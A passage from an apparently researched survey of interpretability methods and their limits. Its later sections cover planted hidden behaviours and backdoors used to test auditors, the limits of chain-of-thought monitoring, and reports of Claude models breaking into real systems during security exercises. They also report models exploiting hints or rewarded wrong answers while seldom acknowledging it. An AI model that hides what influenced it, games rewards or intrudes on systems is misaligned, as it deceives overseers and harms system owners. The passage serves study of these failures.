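Suppose an algorithm computes exclusive-or by counting the ones and checking whether the count is 1. The trainers assign the count to one place in the network. They run the network on (0,1) and on (1,1), then rerun it on (0,1) with the activation at that place copied from the (1,1) run. With its count changed to 2, the algorithm would answer 0, so training penalises the network for any other answer. Training also penalises the network if swapping activations at places with no assigned role changes the answer. The trained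 network has weights more like those of an ordinary network, and its mechanism is known, so explanations can be compared with it.

### When a score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness, so it matters whether a better circuit gets a better faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models: the indirect-object task, completing a range of years so that the end comes after the start ("Greater-Than"), completing a Python function's documentation, and predicting a letter of an acronym.

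They took the known or published circuit for each task and exchanged some of its components for an equal number of others, which gave them many circuits of the same size. Their main score was

F = −average of Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

where p(t) is the probability the whole model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it, and the sum covers all tokens. A perfect match scores 0 and anything else scores less. They then tested each circuit on new prompts. For Greater-Than they measured how often the circuit gave a correct answer, meaning a year later than the starting one, and for the other tasks how often it gave the same answer as the whole model. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on this test.

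The table gives the percentage of pairs of altered circuits that the score misranked, for each way of replacing the activity outside the circuit. Resampling uses activations from another prompt.

| Task | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

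On Greater-Than, scoring with zeros ranked pairs of circuits less accurately than chance, and in the misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher was about 26 percentage points less accurate than the other. But when one of the two circuits was the published indirect-object circuit, zeros misranked only 3.9 percent of pairs, while averages misranked 33.9 percent.

The results were not much better for known mechanisms. In one InterpBench network, scoring with zeros misranked 71.7 percent of the comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the preferred circuits fell short by an average of 61 points. The problem also appeared in circuits that four automatic search methods had found in the pretrained models. Even with resampling, the score misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

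Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to "context distortion". The components inside a circuit still compute, but their inputs come from a network whose other parts now hold replacement values. A circuit may score well because it happens to work with those values. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model, they reversed 96 of the 100 persistent misrankings they had picked for this test.

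These figures do not measure how often a score selects the wrong mechanism, because Geng and colleagues judged circuits by their answers, not by their overlap with the known mechanism. Agreement on answers also ignores how close the probabilities are. Suppose the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 gives a different answer but scores −0.0008, which is almost perfect. A circuit with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 gives the same answer as the model but scores −0.49. It would be reasonable to prefer the first circuit. Near-ties like this are unlikely to explain gaps of 26 or 61 points, though. The test on new prompts also replaced activity outside the circuit by resampling, so it probably shares some of the distortion that Geng and colleagues set out to expose.

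### Training for small circuits

Training a network to have a simpler mechanism can also make explanations easier to check. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the parts it needed for a particular task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

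One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can follow every step of this explanation, which is rare for a trained language model.

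Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Each open bracket contributes less to the average as the text grows, from 0.1 among ten tokens to 0.01 among a hundred. Gao and colleagues used this to correctly predict that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Predicting a new mistake is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing answers the researchers already had.

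Gao and colleagues estimate that models trained to have few connections need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and simplicity, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their work shows that language models can have readable mechanisms made of individual neurons, but ordinary models are not trained to keep their connections few.

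### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test a method on a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts or rules. If the method explains this network as convincingly as it explains a trained one, its explanations can't be evidence of learning.

Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 with saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Some kinds of map changed, as they should, but those from a method called guided backpropagation looked much the same even after the higher layers were randomised. These maps mostly traced the outlines of objects. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted easily assumes that the network recognised the bird, but a simple edge detector produces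 a similar picture without any training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the check with sparse autoencoders, using trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model describe each one. A judge then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to decide whether the feature was active on those tokens.

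In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated trained from random one-layer networks well.

Random networks can score well because the text itself has structure. For example, if the word "serendipitous" always enters the network as the same vector, random layers will scramble it in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can still learn a feature for that word. Describing the feature as "the word 'serendipitous'" will then be accurate, although the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning or use.

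Heap and colleagues found a difference when they asked how many distinct tokens activated each feature. They measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later features were more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed low. The autoencoders had therefore picked up something that training produced, but the usual scores missed it. Language may also be an unusually favourable case for random networks. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

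Tigges and colleagues report 95 percent accuracy on a test in which a judge uses a neuron's description to tell passages that activate it from random text. A neuron in an untrained network might also pass this test if it happened to respond to one word. Their test of whether simulated activations can repair the model's predictions is harder to pass by accident, because an untrained model has no useful predictions to repair.

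Chance can also produce false findings, as a well-known neuroscience study showed. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond because the researchers compared thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that much interpretability research has similar weaknesses. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

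Testing every neuron in a language model for a link with some concept can produce many false positives. Suppose someone tests all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and accepts any result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 tests. About 459 neurons would pass even if none were related to the concept. Keeping the chance of even one false positive near 5 percent would require a threshold of about one in 9 million.

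A stricter threshold would not have removed the features that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers, because those features do respond to the words in their descriptions. Researchers can catch the mistake of treating a reliable response as a sign of learned computation only by comparing the network with an untrained one.

### Planted behaviours

Nobody can write down the whole mechanism of a large language model in advance, but researchers can train one to have a particular hidden behaviour and see whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 such models built to compare auditing methods.

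In one test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. The model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke the usual conventions for writing code. To win, an auditor has to name the motivation, not just list the habits. The test therefore comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring whether someone can explain why a model does something.

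In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors an autoencoder that turns activations into sentences and back again. These auditors were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than auditors without the autoencoder, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Training doesn't directly reward such autoencoders for producing true sentences, so it is valuable to test them on a model whose misalignment is already known. But this tests the investigation as a whole rather than each description, and an auditor might succeed by using one helpful description out of ten and discarding the rest.

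Shone and Dunlap tried the same kind of task with raw neurons. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model (one given further training on a narrow set of examples) with the same neuron in the original. Their test models had three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors, which a particular trigger in the prompt sets off
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely
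- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output although the text seems to have nothing to do with it

Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also report that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in their original training. Labels for neurons can therefore stay useful after further training, so an auditor can describe the neurons once, in the original model, and then look for the ones that finetuning has affected.

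This is good practical evidence for the neuron view, because the auditor had something definite to find and could have failed. But comparing models requires a copy of the original, which an outside auditor may not have, and the comparison would not reveal a behaviour that the original already had.

Planted behaviours can also be too easy to find. Narrow finetuning tends to leave obvious traces of its subject matter in a model's activations, probably because the model overfits to the new examples. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removes most of these traces. A method that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting traces of the finetuning, and it might miss the same behaviour in a model that acquired it gradually.

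### Neurons, components and human judges

Explanations are meant for people, but a judge model's score can't show whether people understand them. Most controlled experiments with human participants have used image classifiers, for which a person can take in a dozen examples at a glance.

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The first principal component is the direction in activation space along which activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. If two neurons always have equal activations, a single component describes both.

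Dey and colleagues compared components with neurons using two numerical measures of completeness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does, and a user study of how easy the explanations were to understand. The most important components did better than the most important neurons on both completeness and ease of understanding. A relatively small number of components accounted for much of the variation in the network's activations and had strong effects on what the network did.

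The last finding matters because variation alone is a poor guide to what a network uses. In the second exclusive-or network, the activations (g1, g2) for the four inputs are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0). Their variance is 0.25 along the direction g1 − g2 and 0.125 along g1 + g2. The first principal component is therefore g1 − g2, with two thirds of the variance. But the output is g1 + g2, which does not depend on that component, so the two neurons explain the answer better than the largest component does.

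Principal components also can't settle the dispute about superposition, because a layer has at most as many of them as it has neurons, whereas a dictionary of learned features can have more. Colin and colleagues (2026) compared such dictionaries with neurons in three experiments with a total of 560 participants, who found the learned features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. The learned features also contributed more to the classifier's decisions than neurons did.

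In a common task in such experiments, participants see images that strongly activate a unit and then choose which of two new images would activate it too. Guessing gives 50 percent, so if participants understand a fraction k of the units and guess on the rest, they will be right on k + (1 − k)/2 of the questions. A score of 80 percent would then mean that they understood 60 percent of the units.

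These are the strongest results from human judges against neuron-by-neuron explanation, and they agree with each other, but it is doubtful how far they extend to current language models. AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that newer designs can have much more readable neurons. The difference between neurons and components in AlexNet may therefore partly reflect how people built and trained networks in 2012. Colin and colleagues' larger experiments are harder to discount, but they also concern images rather than text.

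The best recent evidence for neuron-level explanations of language models comes from automatic judges. A judge model can apply a long, qualified description where a person might lose patience, but it might also miss the same things as the model that wrote the description. A fair comparison would give people descriptions of neurons, learned features and random directions from the same language model, without saying which was which. They would then predict activity on closely related passages as well as random ones. For a neuron like the "John" one, they would also need to see its output.

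Predicting a unit's activity is still easier than predicting the network's answer, which in the first exclusive-or network takes the output weights as well.

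## Proofs about the limits of explanation methods

A proof about the limits of an explanation method covers every network that meets the proof's assumptions, while an experiment can show only that the method failed on the networks tested. The proof's relevance to a real model therefore depends on whether the model meets those assumptions.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

Input attribution explains a single output by giving each input a score for its contribution. Many methods compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black picture. Shapley values switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and average the change each input causes over all possible orders. Integrated gradients, which circuit researchers also use to rank neurons, changes all the inputs together:

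score of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average slope of f in direction j on the straight line from b to x)

where f is the model, x the input and b the baseline.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both give x1 a score of 1/2 in two different models, f = x1 × x2 and g = (x1 + x2)/2, at the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0). In f, switching x1 on adds 0 if it comes before x2 and 1 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/2. The slope of f with respect to x1 equals x2, which averages 1/2 along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients gives the same score. In g, x1 adds 1/2 in either order and the slope is always 1/2.

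| | f = x1 × x2 | g = (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after setting x1 to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The scores for f and g are identical, but removing x1 eliminates all of f's output and only half of g's. No one could tell from the scores alone which would happen.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem extends to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

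The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one input, for example whether it rises or falls. It needs three conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The possible models include some that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and attribution works well for those.

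Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

An example with a single input shows why. Let A = ReLU(x) and B = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½). Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires both scores to be 1. But around x = 1, A is rising and B is falling. If a rule answers "rising" with probability t when the score is 1, it is right about A with probability t and about B with probability 1 − t, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct such a pair for any two behaviours, because a network's slope can change as needed between the baseline and the range in question.

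A score of zero can be equally misleading. ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x gets a score of zero, although the output is falling at x = 1. Shapley values near zero therefore don't establish that a feature has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used them to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of survival.

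The theorem describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B. But the scores can also mislead on average. For example, the function ax² − x has slope 2a − 1 at x = 1. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time if a is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

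Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether to raise or lower an input, and whether the output was sensitive to it. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input could do better on tabular data, but not on images.

They propose running the model many times with the input changed. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores, so it doesn't affect someone who can test the model directly. The same reasoning supports checking attribution graphs by intervening in the original model.

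### The difficulty of finding small circuits

Researchers usually want a circuit to be small, because the whole network counts as a perfect circuit but explains nothing. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find small circuits in networks made only of layers of neurons. One problem they studied is to find at most u neurons that still give the network's answer on a particular input when all the others are removed.

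They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that always solves an NP-complete problem fast, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, since navigation software quickly finds the shortest of an enormous number of routes.

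The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, finding k people in a social network who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the social network into a neural network with one neuron for each person and one for each friendship. The input activates all the person neurons. A friendship neuron is active only if the neurons for both friends are active, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are active.

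For k = 4, the output needs six active friendship neurons. In a circuit of at most 12 neurons, the input and output take two places and the friendships take six, which leaves four for people. Four people can have six friendships among them only if they all know one another, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also find such groups quickly. The network in the proof has only two hidden layers and no weight above 1, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

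Under similar assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on every combination of 100 on-off inputs could take about 10³⁰ runs. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data can fail elsewhere.

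Other searches are easy. A researcher can find neurons that are active on every example of one kind and on none of another by running the examples and checking each neuron. It is also easy to find a circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without. One way is to remove neurons one by one until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit gives the original answer and needs that last neuron, but it may contain many others that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that automatic circuit searches often succeed at this easier task when researchers hope for the harder one.

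Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may be easier to search than networks built to encode social networks, but they think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. A circuit can also be informative without being the smallest. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement are useful even if 150 would have been enough. If the usual belief about NP-complete problems is right, the proof rules out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit. Other guarantees may still be possible, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for automatic circuit discovery.

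Some hard questions also become manageable when a researcher can narrow them down. If 20 neurons might be backups for one another, testing every combination of them takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is. A search is more likely to find a working circuit in a network with many backups, but there will also be more circuits to choose from.

### Choosing between circuits that fit

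Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit in one small exclusive-or network and found 85 perfect ones. Because they checked them all, the result is as certain as a proof for that network, though it is not a general theorem. They treated two explanations as incompatible if both answered the same question with the same kind of simplification, but named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. None of the networks they trained had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect placement for an algorithm.

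The first exclusive-or network shows how two readings can fit equally well. If h1 means "at least one input is on" and h2 means "both inputs are on", the output could mean "h1 and not h2" or "exactly one of h1 and h2". These rules disagree only when h2 is on and h1 is off, which no input produces. An experimenter could force that state, and the output would be −2, whereas the first rule predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. This favours the first rule if negative numbers count as off, but that conclusion depends on both the convention and the forced state.

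The problem also occurs in networks with more than two inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Two explanations of a network can both be true if they describe it at different levels. For example, one might say that the network counts the ones and corrects the count when it reaches two, while another lists the network's multiplications. Méloux and colleagues excluded such pairs by fixing the kind of simplification, so these pairs don't inflate their numbers. They also mention that physicists accept some explanations that do compete. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics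 posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the narrower question of whether two networks share an algorithm, without trying to identify the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, and measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. They count the two networks as equivalent if a network's own variants are no more similar to it than the other network is.

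They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 across families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could study a small model in place of a large one. But the method requires knowing which parts don't matter, and for the language models that information came from earlier circuit studies.

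### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers can also test an explanation by starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network. In causal abstraction, they match each intermediate variable of the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. They then swap in that part's value from another input, as in activation patching, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps where the output matches the prediction.

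A variable need not correspond to a single neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network in which two neurons together represent whether two inputs are equal. One computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and the other ReLU(x2 − x1), so the inputs are equal exactly when the two activations are equal. Researchers often also rotate the activations before swapping them, so that a variable can correspond to any direction.

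Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, provided that:

- the possible inputs could be listed one by one, as finite texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, with enough to spare
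- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own and leave at least one unused in every layer
- the network gives the right answers

The theorem covers swaps between activations that come from real inputs or from earlier swaps of this kind.

A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a hidden layer only copies x1 and x2, and the later layers round both numbers and compute exclusive-or. Someone claims that the hidden layer has already computed v, "both inputs are on", and that the network then answers "at least one is on, and not v". The layer hasn't computed v, but its activations identify the input, so a mapping can calculate v from them and keep everything else in a second number. After v is swapped, the mapping must convert the new pair of numbers back into activations, and any unused activations that give the required answer will do.

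| Original input | v after the swap | Answer the algorithm requires | Activations the mapping picks | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 |

Every swap succeeds, so the false claim gets a perfect score. The calculation of v took place in the mapping.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that ordinary training can find such mappings. They trained flexible mappings between Pythia language models and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The mappings reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

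### Which mappings to allow

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before it was applied to language models. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Critics argued that this made the idea of carrying out a computation trivial. Chalmers, who later proposed thought logging, replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues build on that reply and argue that researchers should use generalisation and prediction to study which mappings to allow.

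The false claim about v fails if only linear mappings are allowed, because v would then have to be a direction in the hidden layer. Replacing the amount of that direction in (1,1) with the amount from (1,0) should change the answer to 1, but this works only if the direction is closer to the x2 axis than to the x1 axis. Using the amount from (0,1) instead should also change the answer to 1, but this works only if the direction is closer to the x1 axis, which contradicts the first condition.

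Sutter and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia model they studied, with 410 million parameters, the score of linear mappings roughly followed the model's own ability as it learned the task. They find this suggestive but have no formal argument for preferring linear mappings. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Hewitt's steering experiments suggest that a network can store some information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss it.

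A mapping can also be tested on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored low. An explanation of how a model identifies the indirect object should work for any name, so the low score is a good reason to reject the mapping. But this check is weaker when the training and test sentences are more alike. When both used the same names, the mappings did well on sentences that were not in the training set.

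*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables requires an additional condition, which gives each one its own separate block.

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. Each step of the explanation must agree with the corresponding part of the network, and so must the steps together. If ten steps were each right 99 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 90 percent of the time. Replacing a part of the network with the explanation's step, translated back into activations, must also leave the output unchanged. The replacement can use only the explanation's variables, so nothing outside those variables can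 carry extra information, as the second number did in the example.

Palumbo and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They concluded that the first layer reads the formula's clauses and the second tries assignments of true and false to the variables. This is more convincing than a high score for swaps alone, but the model is tiny, and they say their conditions may not be sufficient in every case.

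### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Each of these replies adds an assumption, for example that variables are linear or that a mapping should work for new names. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state such assumptions. Economists call them identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measurement supports a particular causal claim. One assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway the network wouldn't normally use. One assumption in using sparse autoencoders is that the learned features are the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide its activity.

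Lin and Liu propose that researchers should state whether their claim is causal, explain what supports the causal reading, and list the assumptions. They also recommend testing at least one assumption and describing how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They examined ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state them. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim needed, and three did so in part. The other two studied how such measures can fail.

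These figures are not estimates for the whole field, because Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person classified them. They also had two people classify 30 papers from titles and abstracts, and again found no section on identification assumptions, but this adds little because an abstract would rarely mention such a section. The two people agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57 percent of the time. Disclosure would let readers see which assumptions two competing circuit explanations each depend on, but it would not settle which explanation is right. Lin and Liu acknowledge this limit, noting that economists still argue about identification.

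*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the steps between taking a measurement and identifying a mechanism. Evidence that a component matters doesn't show what it does, and knowing what each component does doesn't show how the components work together.

They illustrate the last step with an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, activity there was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the time the mice had to move. Comparing the two results suggested that either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

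Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the information is also present in other neurons. If the finding is a pattern across many neurons, the researcher should test whether a few of them are enough to produce the behaviour. The right unit may differ between behaviours, and several levels may each capture part of the same mechanism.

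## Logs and internal checks of deployed AI systems

When a deployed AI system causes harm, investigators usually begin with a transcript. It contains the text the system received, the text it produced and its tool calls, which are requests to run a program, open a web page or use some other outside service. The transcript may also include the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it rarely includes the network's activations.

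Automatic monitors use the same material. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it is now common for one language model to review another's actions, chain of thought or both, and to block an action before it does damage.

Transcripts can also reveal incidents long after they happen, provided the search covers the right ones. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. A fourth incident turned up in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This review found the same four incidents and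 nothing else as severe.

Storing a deployed system's activations would be expensive, since the neuron activations of even a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B take up more than 200,000 times as much space as the text. An operator can recompute them later from the transcript and the weights, but an outside investigator who receives only the transcript can't.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the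 input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. A company therefore needs the current consolidated text to know its deadline.

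An event log of this kind doesn't contain reasons. The two exclusive-or networks would leave identical event logs for all four inputs, because their outputs are the same even though their calculations differ. A lender's log could show which application a system refused, when and on what data, but not whether the refusal depended on income or on a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. Someone with access to the system could use the log to investigate, by rerunning the application with another postcode. Article 86 of the Act separately entitles people affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the system's role from the organisation that used it.

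### Do models mention the hints they use?

A chain of thought looks much more like an account of reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or a piece of metadata, that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39 percent of the time.

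This test doesn't require recording the network's activations. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so if the answer changes, that is good evidence that the hint had an effect, and a chain of thought that leaves it out is incomplete. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, training rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints but usually mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

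Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the main experiment on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

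The exact rates depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. An operator who saved only the final answers would also lose most of the evidence, since a keyword count found some acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence internally and suppress it in their answers. The count doesn't establish that, because a chain of thought is also written output and a model may leave its working out of a short answer.

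The more often a model acknowledges the hints it uses, the more strongly a log with no mention of a hint suggests that the model didn't use one. Suppose a model relies on a forbidden hint in 20 answers out of 100, mentions it in a quarter of those 20, and never mentions a hint it didn't use. Then 95 logs contain no mention, and 15 of them come from answers that relied on the hint. Seeing no mention in a log therefore lowers the probability of reliance only from 20 percent to about 16 percent. If the model mentioned the hint in nine out of ten answers that relied on it, the probability would fall to about 2 percent.

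Those figures assume the model is equally likely to acknowledge every hint, which may be far from true. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

A chain of thought can omit some influences and still be useful to a monitor, which only needs the text to differ when the model misbehaves. Baker and colleagues have defended monitoring on this basis. Monitoring works best when the model can't do the task without writing. A model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, but may need notes for a long calculation or a plan with many steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this dependence by inserting errors into the written reasoning and checking whether they change what follows. It concludes that task difficulty affects how much the writing shapes the answer.

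### Less writing, and writing under pressure

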